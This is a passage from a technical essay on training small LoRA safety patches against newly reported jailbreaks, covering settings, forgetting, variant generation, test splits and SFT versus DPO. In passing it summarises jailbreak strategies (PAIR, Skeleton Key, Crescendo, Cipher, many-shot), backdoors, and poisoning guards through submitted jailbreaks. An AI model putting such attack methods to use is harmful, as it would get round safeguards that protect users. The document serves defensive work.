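In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) dispute the idea that smaller batches are always better. They trained Llama 2 on mathematics and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Batch size still changed accuracy by more than 10 points, and the smallest was not the best. The best batch size was about the same across ranks and for models with 7 and 13 billion weights, but with larger datasets they could use larger batches without losing accuracy. A team could therefore save compute by tuning the batch size on a small model, provided that it uses the full dataset.

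Their smallest dataset had 25,000 examples, several times as many as a typical patch, so their results suggest using a small batch for a patch. A small batch also gives B more updates in which to grow from zero. With 4,000 examples, a batch size of 16 gives 250 updates per pass, while a batch size of 256 gives only 16.

### Forgetting and intruder dimensions

Two models can perform equally well on the task they were trained for and still differ on other tasks. Any training can cause forgetting, in which a model gets worse at things it could do before. Testing a safety patch only against attacks would miss this.

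LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. When Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming, the fully fine-tuned one averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, while a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. The LoRA model had also learned less programming, which could explain some of the difference. But a rank-256 LoRA model learned as much as the fully fine-tuned one and still forgot less. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, LoRA's advantage nearly disappeared. The rank-256 model averaged 56.7% after 16 passes through the training data, and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 55.9%.

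Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. These directions are called singular vectors, and the term's strength is called its singular value. The terms with the largest singular values have the most influence on what the matrix does.

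Full fine-tuning left the strongest singular vectors nearly unchanged, while LoRA introduced some new ones among the strongest. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular vector of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical.

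An intruder dimension is a combination of the original singular vectors that isn't similar to any one of them. In a matrix with 4,096 dimensions, for example, an equal mix of all the original singular vectors has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each. LoRA has few directions to work with, so a large change along one of them can become one of the strongest terms in the matrix. Full fine-tuning can spread the same amount of change over thousands of directions. In line with this explanation, a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics produced no intruder dimensions, while adapters with ranks up to 256 did.

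The number of intruder dimensions was strongly correlated with forgetting in RoBERTa, a small language model (rank correlation 0.97), and less strongly in Llama 2 7B (0.59). It was not significantly related to accuracy on the trained task in either model.

Intruder dimensions and forgetting could be correlated because longer training increases both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also altered the intruder dimensions directly. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, and accuracy on the mathematics test fell by 0.1%. When they instead weakened original singular vectors of similar strength, forgetting got worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause much of LoRA's forgetting and that the trained task barely depends on their full strength.

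Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and at the highest rates LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 gave the same task accuracy as setting it to twice the rank, but it produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. The number of intruder dimensions also grew with the size of the training set before levelling off. A small safety update trained at a moderate learning rate should therefore cause little forgetting.

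Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model lost its earlier abilities faster than under full fine-tuning, with the lowest ranks doing worst. A developer who merges a new patch every month might run into the same problem, although the tasks in this test were more varied than a series of refusal patches would be.

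*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) tries to predict when intruder dimensions appear by deriving an update strength for each layer above which one should emerge. The predictions were within a factor of two on 82% of layers, though intruders tended to appear at somewhat lower strengths than predicted. Using these thresholds to limit each layer's update cut forgetting by 62% in the model most prone to it, the best result among the models tested, with no loss on the trained task. A developer could use such a limit to make a patch safer without collecting more data.

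LoRA's tendency to preserve what the model already knows can also be a disadvantage, because a patch has to make the model stop doing something. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines this with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. It reports that full fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors more effectively than LoRA, because full fine-tuning overwrites the weights that contain them and LoRA leaves those weights in place. A refusal patch trained with LoRA could have the same weakness.

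### Variants of LoRA

A study by He and colleagues found that plain LoRA with good settings matched or beat most of its variants, and two further studies help explain why the variants had looked better. Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then properly tuned nine variants and plain LoRA. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten came within 0.84 points of one another, and the differences in most other tests were under 2 points.

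The PiSSA variant starts the adapter from the strongest singular vectors of the original matrix and the MiLoRA variant starts from the weakest, yet the papers that introduced them both reported gains on the same tests. Lee and Lee attribute this contradiction to batch size. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and each paper had used the batch size that suited its method. When each method used its best batch size, plain LoRA outperformed both variants.

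PiSSA is also less convenient for a patch. Its adapter doesn't start at zero, so PiSSA subtracts the adapter's starting value from the base weights before training. The developer must therefore convert the trained adapter before it will work on an ordinary copy of the base model.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there are reasons other than accuracy to use a variant, and some recent ones aim to reduce forgetting. *Least but not Last* (2026) trains singular components from the middle of the range, between those that PiSSA and MiLoRA use. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the model's existing knowledge. This preserved about 4 percentage points more of the original performance than plain LoRA did, but a stronger penalty also made the model learn more slowly or learn less. A team could try one of these variants if a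 plain LoRA patch causes too much forgetting, but I see little reason to start with one.

### Starting settings for a small patch

The following settings are a reasonable starting point for a patch with a few thousand examples on a model with around 8 billion weights. I inferred them from the experiments above, and nobody has shown that they are the best for safety training.

| Setting | Start with | Signs of a wrong choice |
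|---|---|---|
| Rank | 16 | Too low: the loss matches a higher-rank run at first, then falls more slowly. Too high: a bigger file with almost the same loss |
| α | 32 | Too low: slow learning, and more forgetting at high ranks. Too high: the same signs as a high learning rate |
| Layers | All attention and MLP matrices | Attention only: slow learning that a higher rank doesn't fix |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, with a cosine decay; also try 0.0001 and 0.001 | Too low: the patch seems to do nothing. Too high: the loss rises again, general abilities drop, or responses never end |
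| Batch size | 16 | Too large: few updates and a higher final loss |
| Passes through the data | 1, or 2 at most | Too many: the loss on unseen examples rises and the model follows ordinary instructions less well |

Rank 16 is a compromise that provides far more capacity than the estimate calls for and keeps the file under 100 MB. If time allows, a second run at rank 64 would show whether the lower rank is limiting the patch. The limit of two training passes comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who found that further passes made the model worse at following general instructions without improving its performance on the customers' tasks.

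A developer can choose between runs by comparing their loss on examples kept out of training. O'Neill and colleagues found that, with the model, dataset and training method held fixed, runs with lower loss generally gave answers that were graded higher. If two runs have nearly equal loss, the one with the lower learning rate is the safer choice because it probably caused less forgetting. The held-out examples need to include harmless requests with helpful answers, or the comparison will miss over-refusal.

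## Building the training set from a few observed attacks

The settings above are meant for a few thousand training examples, but a developer who has just learned of a failure may have only one or two. Developers usually generate most of the rest by having a language model rewrite the reported attacks. How well they do this largely determines whether the patch blocks the method behind an attack or only the reported prompts.

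To illustrate the steps with a harmless example, suppose a reading app's assistant must not reveal how a novel ends. It refuses direct questions, but a user reports that it named the murderer when asked to fill in a quiz sheet.

### Confirming and naming the failure

A model's responses vary from run to run, so the developer should first repeat the reported prompt several times, using the same model and system prompt that customers use. This gives a rough success rate for the attack and shows which reports can't be reproduced.

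Next, the developer has to find out how general the failure is. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak into an exploit, which gets past the model's safety training, and a payload, which is the harmful request. When a prompt produces a harmful response, the paper's system separates the two and tries the same exploit with ten other payloads, each asking for a different kind of harm. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, it counts the exploit as a general jailbreak. An exploit that works for only one request usually fails this test, because the model either refuses the new payloads or keeps answering the old one. The system recognised 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

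The developer of the reading app could try the quiz sheet with ten other novels. If the assistant gives away seven of the endings, the failure is probably "spoilers obtained through form-filling", and the quiz sheet is one case of it. This description determines what the training variants will have in common. Describing the failure as "quizzes about this novel" would lead to a patch for only one book, while describing it as "all forms" would risk making the assistant refuse harmless requests.

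Examples from public collections also need checking. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in an existing collection, and kept only about 900. Many of the discarded prompts were long stories written to obtain one explicit scene.

### Generating variants from one example

The best evidence that a single example can be enough comes from Peng and colleagues. They built a benchmark from six attack strategies and made an unseen variant of each:

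| Strategy | What the attacker does | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the request until it works | Also distorts the wording |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside an innocuous task | Uses a different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds a further instruction |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
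| Crescendo | Approaches the request over several turns | Also encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in code | Uses a different code |

They ran the strategies on three sets of 100 harmful requests: one to produce the attacks for training, one to test the known strategies, and one to test the unseen variants. The sets shared no requests, so a defence could not do well by memorising topics.

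In the hardest setting, the defender saw one successful attack per strategy. Llama 3.1 70B then made 1,000 attempts at a variant of each, first summarising the strategy and then applying it to a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues gave these variants to five defences:

- an input guard, Llama Guard 2 8B, fine-tuned on the variants
- the same guard without training, but with the five most similar attacks in its prompt
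- a simple classifier that works on numerical summaries of the text
- a set of text patterns, written by a language model, that block any prompt they match
- a reminder added to the user's prompt, which a language model revised until the attack failed

The tests used GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as the answering models. The fine-tuned guard did best. With one example per strategy, it cut the ASR by 99.6% on known strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over the three models. The text patterns also cut the ASR more than 15-fold on known strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the guard did, as expected of a method that matches exact wording.

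Peng and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained the guard with LoRA, using rank 8, α = 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001. They made one pass through about 6,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts. (For GPT-4o there were about 5,000 attacks, because one strategy never worked on it.) At 32 examples per update, this took roughly 375 updates, so a small adapter and a short run were enough.

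After training, the researchers adjusted the guard's threshold until the system refused as often on the training data as it had before. The lower attack success rate (ASR) therefore can't simply come from a stricter threshold.

### Why the number of variants mattered more than the generator

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of variants and the model that wrote them. With no variants, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks, averaged over known strategies and unseen variants. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, it let through about 1.3%, a ninefold improvement. The generators ranged from 8 to 405 billion weights. Replacing the weakest with the strongest cut the attack success rate by only about 40%, and a stronger generator did not always give a better guard. They call this gain modest in one place and substantial in another, but it is clearly smaller than the gain from adding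 variants.

When there were fewer variants, the researchers repeated examples to keep the training set the same size. Only the variety of examples differed, so longer training doesn't explain the ninefold improvement.

A likely explanation is that a single example gives the guard too many ways to recognise it. The topic, length and phrasing all distinguish the attack from harmless prompts, and using any of them will lower the loss. A thousand variants differ in topic and wording, so the strategy is the most reliable feature they share. This fits how LoRA trains, since every example pushes A's rows towards its own input vectors. Over many varied examples, the components these vectors share add up, while the others partly cancel out.

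The generator's task is also fairly easy, since it only has to copy a strategy and change the request. A stronger model might be worse at this if its safety training makes it refuse more often. Peng and colleagues list such refusals as a possible reason for the uneven results, along with the diversity of the variants and how closely the generator resembles the model that produced the attacks.

A generator that doesn't refuse can still produce faulty variants. In one published failure, it was supposed to write a request for a weapon but wrote one for an emergency warning signal made from household items. If the developer labels that prompt as harmful, the patch will train the model to refuse a harmless request. When time is limited, it makes more sense to generate many variants with a moderately capable model and remove the bad ones than to search for the best generator.

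### What Rapid Response leaves open

The experiment is good evidence for the data procedure, but weaker evidence about how well a patch to the answering model would work. A guard only has to label a prompt as safe or unsafe, while such a patch has to change what the model writes, with no threshold to adjust afterwards if the model refuses too much.

The unseen variants were also closely related to the attacks in the training set, which included an example of each of the six strategies, so the results don't show how the guard would handle a seventh. The attackers didn't get to study the updated guard for gaps, either.

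Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, came closest to repeating the experiment. They built a guard on GPT-2, a small, old language model, and updated it with LoRA on one jailbreak at a time. They tested it on 50 other prompts of the same attack type. Across ten types, the guard needed a median of two updates to reach its best score, although encoded attacks took longer.

They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA blocked 99% of the test attacks on average, and full fine-tuning blocked 100%. On plainly worded prompts, LoRA had an F1 score of 85% and full fine-tuning had 80%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags.

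The 80% F1 score on plainly worded prompts is suspicious because a guard that flagged every prompt would do about as well. With 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, it would score 80.3%, assuming that F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class. The updates contained only jailbreaks, and full fine-tuning may have taught the guard to flag nearly everything. If so, its perfect record against attacks is little evidence that it can tell them apart from safe prompts.

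Evidence about unfamiliar strategies is scarcer and less encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested each update only on the type of attack it was built from. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained with LoRA on ten attack methods and leaves other methods to future work. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, yet it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods missing from its training data.

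The procedure also relies on reports from strangers. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can corrupt a guard through the jailbreaks they submit, even when only 1% of its training data is tainted. Developers should therefore record which report each variant came from and have someone read a sample before training.

### Writing the target responses

Training a guard requires only a label for each prompt, but training the answering model requires a response for it to imitate. Arif and colleagues took these responses from a safer model. They needed only its outputs, not its weights, so a developer could use a model available only as an online service.

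Preference training also needs a worse response to each prompt, so they used the flawed model's own output. They scored both responses for risk and discarded pairs with scores that were too close, because the model would have learned little from them about the difference between safe and unsafe responses. They also discarded pairs in which the preferred response was itself too risky, because the model would have learned to choose a mildly harmful answer over a very harmful one.

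The published test for closeness uses the absolute difference between the scores, so it could keep a pair in which the preferred response is riskier, as long as that response's risk is below the limit. A developer can avoid this by requiring the preferred response to have the lower score.

People who write the responses themselves have to decide what a good one looks like. For the quiz sheet, there are at least three options:

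- A flat refusal: "I can't help with that."
- An explained refusal: "I can't fill this in, because question 4 asks who the murderer is."
- A safe partial answer, which fills in the questions about the setting and the suspects and leaves question 4 blank.

Arif and colleagues used whatever the safer model wrote, so their results don't show which of these works best. The way training works suggests some differences between them.

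A flat refusal is easy to write and reveals nothing harmful. But if every attack in the training set gets the same refusal, the model may learn to give it whenever a prompt looks like an attack, and so refuse every quiz sheet. The model also learns mostly from the first few words, because the rest of a stock sentence is easy to predict once it has begun. An attack that gets the model to start its response differently could then bypass much of the patch.

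To explain a refusal, the model has to identify what it is refusing. For example, to write that question 4 asks who the murderer is, it has to find the request for a spoiler in the form. This should teach it to refuse because of the request rather than the form. The explanation must not give away any spoilers, so "I can't tell you that it was the gardener" would be a poor training example.

Partial answers are the most useful to someone with a legitimate purpose, and they suit requests that mix harmless and harmful parts. They also take the most work, because a person who knows the subject must check each one for harmful information. In a dangerous field, details that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A sensible default is a short refusal with an explanation, in varied wording, with partial answers where the harmless part is easy to separate and flat refusals where any explanation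 would reveal too much.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

The training set also needs requests that the model should answer. Without them, the model may start refusing harmless requests, as Mou and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues used as many harmless prompts as attacks, and took the harmless ones from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that they used to measure over-refusal. They acknowledge that training probably helped the guard adapt to that source, which would partly explain its low refusal rate.

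Ordinary conversations may also be too easy to distinguish from attacks. Few contain coded text or elaborate role-play, so a model can rely on form. It would then refuse a teacher who wants a quiz about a novel's setting. Look-alikes remove this shortcut because they are harmless requests in the same form as the attack.

Other look-alikes should share the attack's vocabulary. Someone using the reading app might ask how a war ended or how to write a good ending. Both questions use words that appear in spoiler requests but have nothing to do with spoilers.

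Honest users have little reason to use some attack methods, such as a script that tells the model to ignore its rules, so these methods don't need harmless look-alikes in the training set. But forms, translation and role-play have ordinary uses, so the model should keep responding to them.

The base model's own answers make good targets for the harmless prompts, after any mistaken refusals are removed. The model already gives these answers high probability, so training on them changes the weights very little unless the refusal examples have started to lower that probability.

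### Holding out test cases by attack type

When the data consists of generated variants, holding out a random tenth of it, the simplest way to get a test set, is almost the same as testing on the training set. Hundreds of variants of one report share its strategy and much of its wording.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how misleading random splits can be. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With random splits on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt) was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

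One cause was that prompts from the same dataset resemble one another. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source was enough to label their prompts correctly. The gap might be smaller or larger for a guard trained with LoRA, but a patch can learn the same kind of shortcut if all its attacks come from one generator and all its harmless prompts from a chat log.

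A developer should therefore leave entire attack types out of training. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did this with a small fine-tuned detector. When they split the data at random, the detector found 98.3% of jailbreaks. When they left out appeals to ethics, which resembled the other types least, it found 92% of them. When they left out either of two types that claim special powers for the model, it still found all the jailbreaks of that type, because closely related types remained in the training data.

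These figures may be too high. Another classifier had assigned most of the type labels, with an accuracy of just over 80%, so some prompts of each left-out type probably stayed in training under the wrong label. Even so, the figures are a reason to hold out a whole family of related attacks. In the reading app, quiz sheets and crossword grids are both form-filling, so training on one and testing on the other would be a poor measure of performance on a new kind of attack.

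The harmful requests have to be separate too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public attack set whose prompts repeat one request and differ mainly in the text added after it. A detector could do well on that set just by recognising the request. The replacement set combines the same attack method with 850 different requests.

A developer with a dated log of attacks can also train on the earlier ones and test on the later ones. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This test resembles real use because the later data mixes old and new attacks, but a developer can't run it for a failure discovered yesterday.

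### A worked example with 4,000 examples

Suppose the reading app's developer has confirmed reports of four methods for obtaining spoilers: forms, role-play, gradual questioning and coded text. The developer chooses 300 novels, using 200 for training, 40 for comparing training runs and 60 for the final test, and leaves coded text out of training for now.

A language model writes three variants of each of the other three methods for each of the 200 novels, which makes 1,800 attacks. Checks remove 300 that are near-duplicates or no longer ask for the ending. The full training set is:

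| Prompts | Number | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiler requests using the three methods | 1,500 | Explained refusal or safe partial answer |
| Direct spoiler requests, one per novel | 200 | Explained refusal |
| Harmless requests using the same three methods | 1,500 | Helpful answer |
| Harmless requests with similar vocabulary | 300 | Helpful answer |
| Ordinary requests to the app | 500 | The base model's own answer |
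| Total | 4,000 | |

The model should refuse or partly refuse 1,700 of these and fully answer 2,300. Each harmless request that uses one of the three methods matches one of the attacks, so the method alone doesn't predict the right response.

The final test uses only the 60 remaining novels. One spoiler request per novel for each of the three trained methods gives 180 cases. Another 180 use variants of these methods that were not in the training set, such as crossword grids in place of quiz sheets. People or a different language model should write the variants, or the test may only show that the patch recognises the first generator's style. Two coded requests per novel add 120 cases of a method left out of the patch's training. Another 240 harmless requests, one per novel for each of the four methods, measure over-refusal.

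The size of each test limits what the developer can conclude. If none of the 180 attacks with trained methods succeeds, the true ASR could still be as high as about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. If none of the 120 coded requests succeeds, it could still be as high as 2.5%. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but cases built from the same template are not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

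If the developer left coded text out of the released patch's training set, the patch would have no examples of a known attack. The developer can instead train four trial patches, leaving out a different method each time, and test each patch on the method left out of its training. These tests roughly estimate how well a patch handles a new method, although the estimate will be too optimistic if the four methods are closely related. The developer can then train the released patch on all four. With 500 attacks and 500 matching harmless requests per method, its training set grows to 5,000 examples.

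## Training the patch and measuring its side effects

Once the training set is ready, the developer chooses a loss to minimise. Supervised refusal training teaches the model to write a particular safe response, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. In the main published comparison, supervised training with LoRA blocked many more jailbreaks than DPO with LoRA, and the models kept most of their general ability. There is much less evidence on whether supervised training with LoRA makes a model refuse harmless requests.

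### Supervised refusal training and DPO

In supervised refusal training, each example has a prompt x and a safe response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after seeing the prompt and the first token. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, that word adds 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the word adds only 0.1. This is the same loss as in any supervised fine-tuning.

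The harmful answer doesn't appear in this loss. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1.

DPO uses both a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt. Let s be the change that the patch makes to the log probability of the safe response:

s = log p(safe | x) with the patch − log p(safe | x) without it

Let u be the same quantity for the unsafe response. The loss is

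loss = −log σ(β(s − u)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β is a constant, often around 0.1. B starts at zero, so s and u are both zero and the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that training brings s to 5 and u to −15. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13. The strength of the next update depends on 1 − σ(β(s − u)), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. DPO therefore eases off once it has separated a pair, while supervised training continues until the safe response is almost certain.

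The loss depends only on the difference between s and u, so s = −5 and u = −25 would give the same loss. In that case the safe response has become less likely than before, and some third response, possibly nonsense, has become more likely. A developer who uses DPO should read the model's responses as well as monitor the loss.

DPO needs fewer computing resources with LoRA, because switching the adapter off gives the model's probabilities without the patch. Full fine-tuning needs either a separate copy of the original model or a record of its probabilities made before training.

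### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same jailbreaks

Mou and colleagues compared the two losses and the two kinds of training on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their 4,000 jailbreak prompts covered 15 types of attack. GPT-4 wrote the safe responses, and the dataset's makers corrected by hand those that turned out to be unsafe. Each prompt also came with an unsafe response for DPO. Some of the full fine-tuning runs mixed in 12,000 general examples, while the LoRA runs used only safety data.

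The table shows the ASR on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. It also shows the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | MMLU | Mistral 7B: ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 54.48% | 40.05% | 70.43% | 56.70% | 56.81% |
| Supervised, LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49% | 7.80% | 69.47% | 7.15% | 53.36% |
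| Supervised, full | 0.05% | 9.34% | 0.05% | 67.22% | 0.00% | 6.25% |
| Supervised, full, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41% | 16.25% | 68.84% | 29.35% | 55.50% |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.15% | 54.40% | 29.40% | 70.20% | 40.00% | 55.12% |
| DPO, full | 6.45% | 11.83% | 15.95% | 69.98% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 21.15% | 54.98% | 29.95% | 70.50% | 37.20% | 53.04% |

LoRA worked best with supervised training on Llama, where it blocked nearly all the attacks and lowered the model's MMLU score by one point. Llama's score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems fell only from 45.8% to 45.6%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 32.6%.

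The other models did less well. More than 7% of the attacks still worked on Qwen and Mistral after the LoRA patch. Mistral's score fell by 3.5 points (about 6%) on MMLU and by about 5% on MT-Bench, which grades conversations. When Mou and colleagues patched a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, its attack success rate fell from 29.55% to 6.10%, but so did its mathematics score, from 74.8% to 71.0%.

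DPO with LoRA preserved general ability slightly better than supervised training, but it cut the ASR by only 27% to 39%, compared with 81% to 98% for supervised training. Part of this gap may be because DPO had less training. In full fine-tuning, the researchers made three passes through the data for supervised training and only one for DPO, but they don't give separate numbers for LoRA. If the LoRA runs followed the same pattern, one pass at a low learning rate may have been too short for an adapter that starts at zero. On this evidence, supervised training is still the better choice for a quick patch.

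The way the researchers scored MMLU may explain part of the collapse under full fine-tuning. They counted an answer as correct only if it started with the right option, so a model that began with an explanation got no credit. Full fine-tuning with DPO cut Llama's MMLU score to 11.83%, but its mathematics score stayed at 45.8% and its conversation score hardly changed. Full supervised training on mixed data raised Llama's MMLU score by nine points, and 12,000 general examples are unlikely to have taught it that much. A change in how the model formats its answers could explain both the drop and the gain in MMLU. The drop in mathematics after full supervised training is better evidence of real damage, although some of it could come from refusals.

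Under full fine-tuning, mixing general examples into the training data restored most of the lost ability but also removed much of the protection. The added examples were ordinary instructions, so the result doesn't show what effect harmless prompts that resemble the attacks would have. The researchers also didn't train LoRA on mixed data, so their results don't justify leaving harmless examples out of a LoRA patch.

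The rank made little difference in these tests. Very high ranks weakened the protection slightly, and very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more. The 14-billion-weight model did best at rank 16.

The learning rate for LoRA was 0.00001, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. That ratio is typical, but the rate itself is a thirtieth of 0.0003, a sensible starting point for ordinary tasks. If a patch damages other abilities, a lower rate is worth trying before anything more complicated.

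### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Safety training can make them much worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether LoRA avoids it. They trained three reasoning models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on harmful questions paired with target responses. Every target response had one short sentence of working about not answering, followed by a refusal.

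LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models, with some small losses, such as in programming for the largest model. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices were enough, and in competition mathematics they gave a better balance of safety and ability than higher ranks. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP, worked as well or better. In the largest model, adapting the up-projection in only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as adapting it in all of them.

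Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning may be unfair because they used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both. Mou and colleagues used a rate 50 times lower for full fine-tuning, so an excessive rate may have caused some of the damage that Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute to full fine-tuning itself.

Their safety tests also contained only openly harmful questions. They left out jailbreaks because these usually require other defences as well, such as input guards. Rank 1 may therefore be enough to teach a reasoning model to refuse openly harmful requests, but not to recognise several kinds of disguised ones.

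Xue and Mirzasoleiman also propose a theory of when LoRA works. They analyse a simple linear model that has learned one task and then trains on another. If the adapter's rank is larger than the new task requires by an amount Δ, the loss on the old task is at most about

C × Δ/D

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task entirely, and D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. With a rank four higher than necessary, the limit is 26% of C if D is 15.5, and 3% of C if D is 118.5. A complex ability such as reasoning would presumably have a large D and suffer little from a patch. The theory assumes from the start that the two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions, so it can't show that safety and reasoning really are separate in this way.

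The theory predicts that LoRA will do more damage when the old ability is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2 1.5B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and ability. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mou and colleagues, whose models were also trained to follow instructions but lost little ability. Those models were roughly five to nine times as large and were evaluated on different tests, so the cause could be size rather than the kind of ability. Results from an 8-billion-weight model therefore may not carry over to a very small one.

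### Cases where LoRA safety training did damage

LoRA safety training can also harm a model of ordinary size. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, trained Llama 3 8B with three more aggressive methods, all of which used LoRA:

- ReFAT teaches the model to refuse even when the training code removes the internal signal that normally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.
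- CAT finds small changes to the input vectors that make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite them.
- CB, short for circuit breakers, pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful text away from their original values and keeps those for harmless text the same.

The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless requests that sound risky. The researchers then tested the models on 200 harmful requests, both unmodified and with six kinds of jailbreak. They sampled ten responses to each attack and counted it as a success if any of them was harmful. The table compares each method with and without their remedy:

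| Training | Average ASR | Mathematics word problems solved | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 75.4% | 98% |
| ReFAT | 12.3% | 73.8% | 98% |
| ReFAT with the remedy | 9.7% | 75.5% | 98% |
| CAT | 19.1% | 51.9% | 70% |
| CAT with the remedy | 10.2% | 73.7% | 93% |
| CB | 2.6% | 75.7% | 84% |
| CB with the remedy | 2.5% | 75.7% | 96% |

CAT did by far the most damage and gave little protection. It used rank 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate that Mou and colleagues used for LoRA, so poor settings may explain some of this result. Gu and colleagues didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which might have done worse. But their results show that LoRA doesn't by itself protect a model's other abilities, even when half the training data is harmless.

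Their remedy changes where the adapter starts. It splits each base matrix into its singular vectors and gives each output direction two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the direction lies within the 128 main directions of the matrix's output on safety examples, and the second does the same for ordinary examples. Subtracting the second score from the first favours directions that matter for safety but little for anything else. The adapter starts with the singular vectors that have the largest difference, each with a strength of zero, so unlike PiSSA it requires no change to the base weights.

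The remedy helped all three methods, but choosing the right singular vectors may not be the main reason. As a control, the researchers started the adapter with randomly chosen singular vectors of the base matrix. For CAT, the average score on general ability and harmless requests was 56.6 with ordinary LoRA, 76.4 with random vectors and 76.8 with the selected ones, so nearly all the improvement came from some other part of the new design. With ReFAT, the selection accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, but the total improvement was under two points.

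The controls are less useful for judging safety. For CAT, the paper lists the same seven attack success rates for randomly chosen vectors as for those with the largest singular values, which looks like a copying error.

The remedy needs extra calibration data and custom code, so a developer in a hurry should first lower the learning rate or the rank, and use the remedy if the patch still does too much damage.

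### The orthogonality explanation

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's small side effects geometrically. Singular value decomposition gives the input directions that the base matrix W acts on and those that the patch's update BA acts on. If the two sets are perpendicular, any input that combines them splits into a part that only W acts on and a part that only BA acts on. The patch could then add refusals without disturbing what the model already does.

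To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity between each of the 8 strongest input directions of W and each of the 8 strongest of the update, and recorded the largest of the 64 values for each matrix. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, this maximum was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, but it was generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

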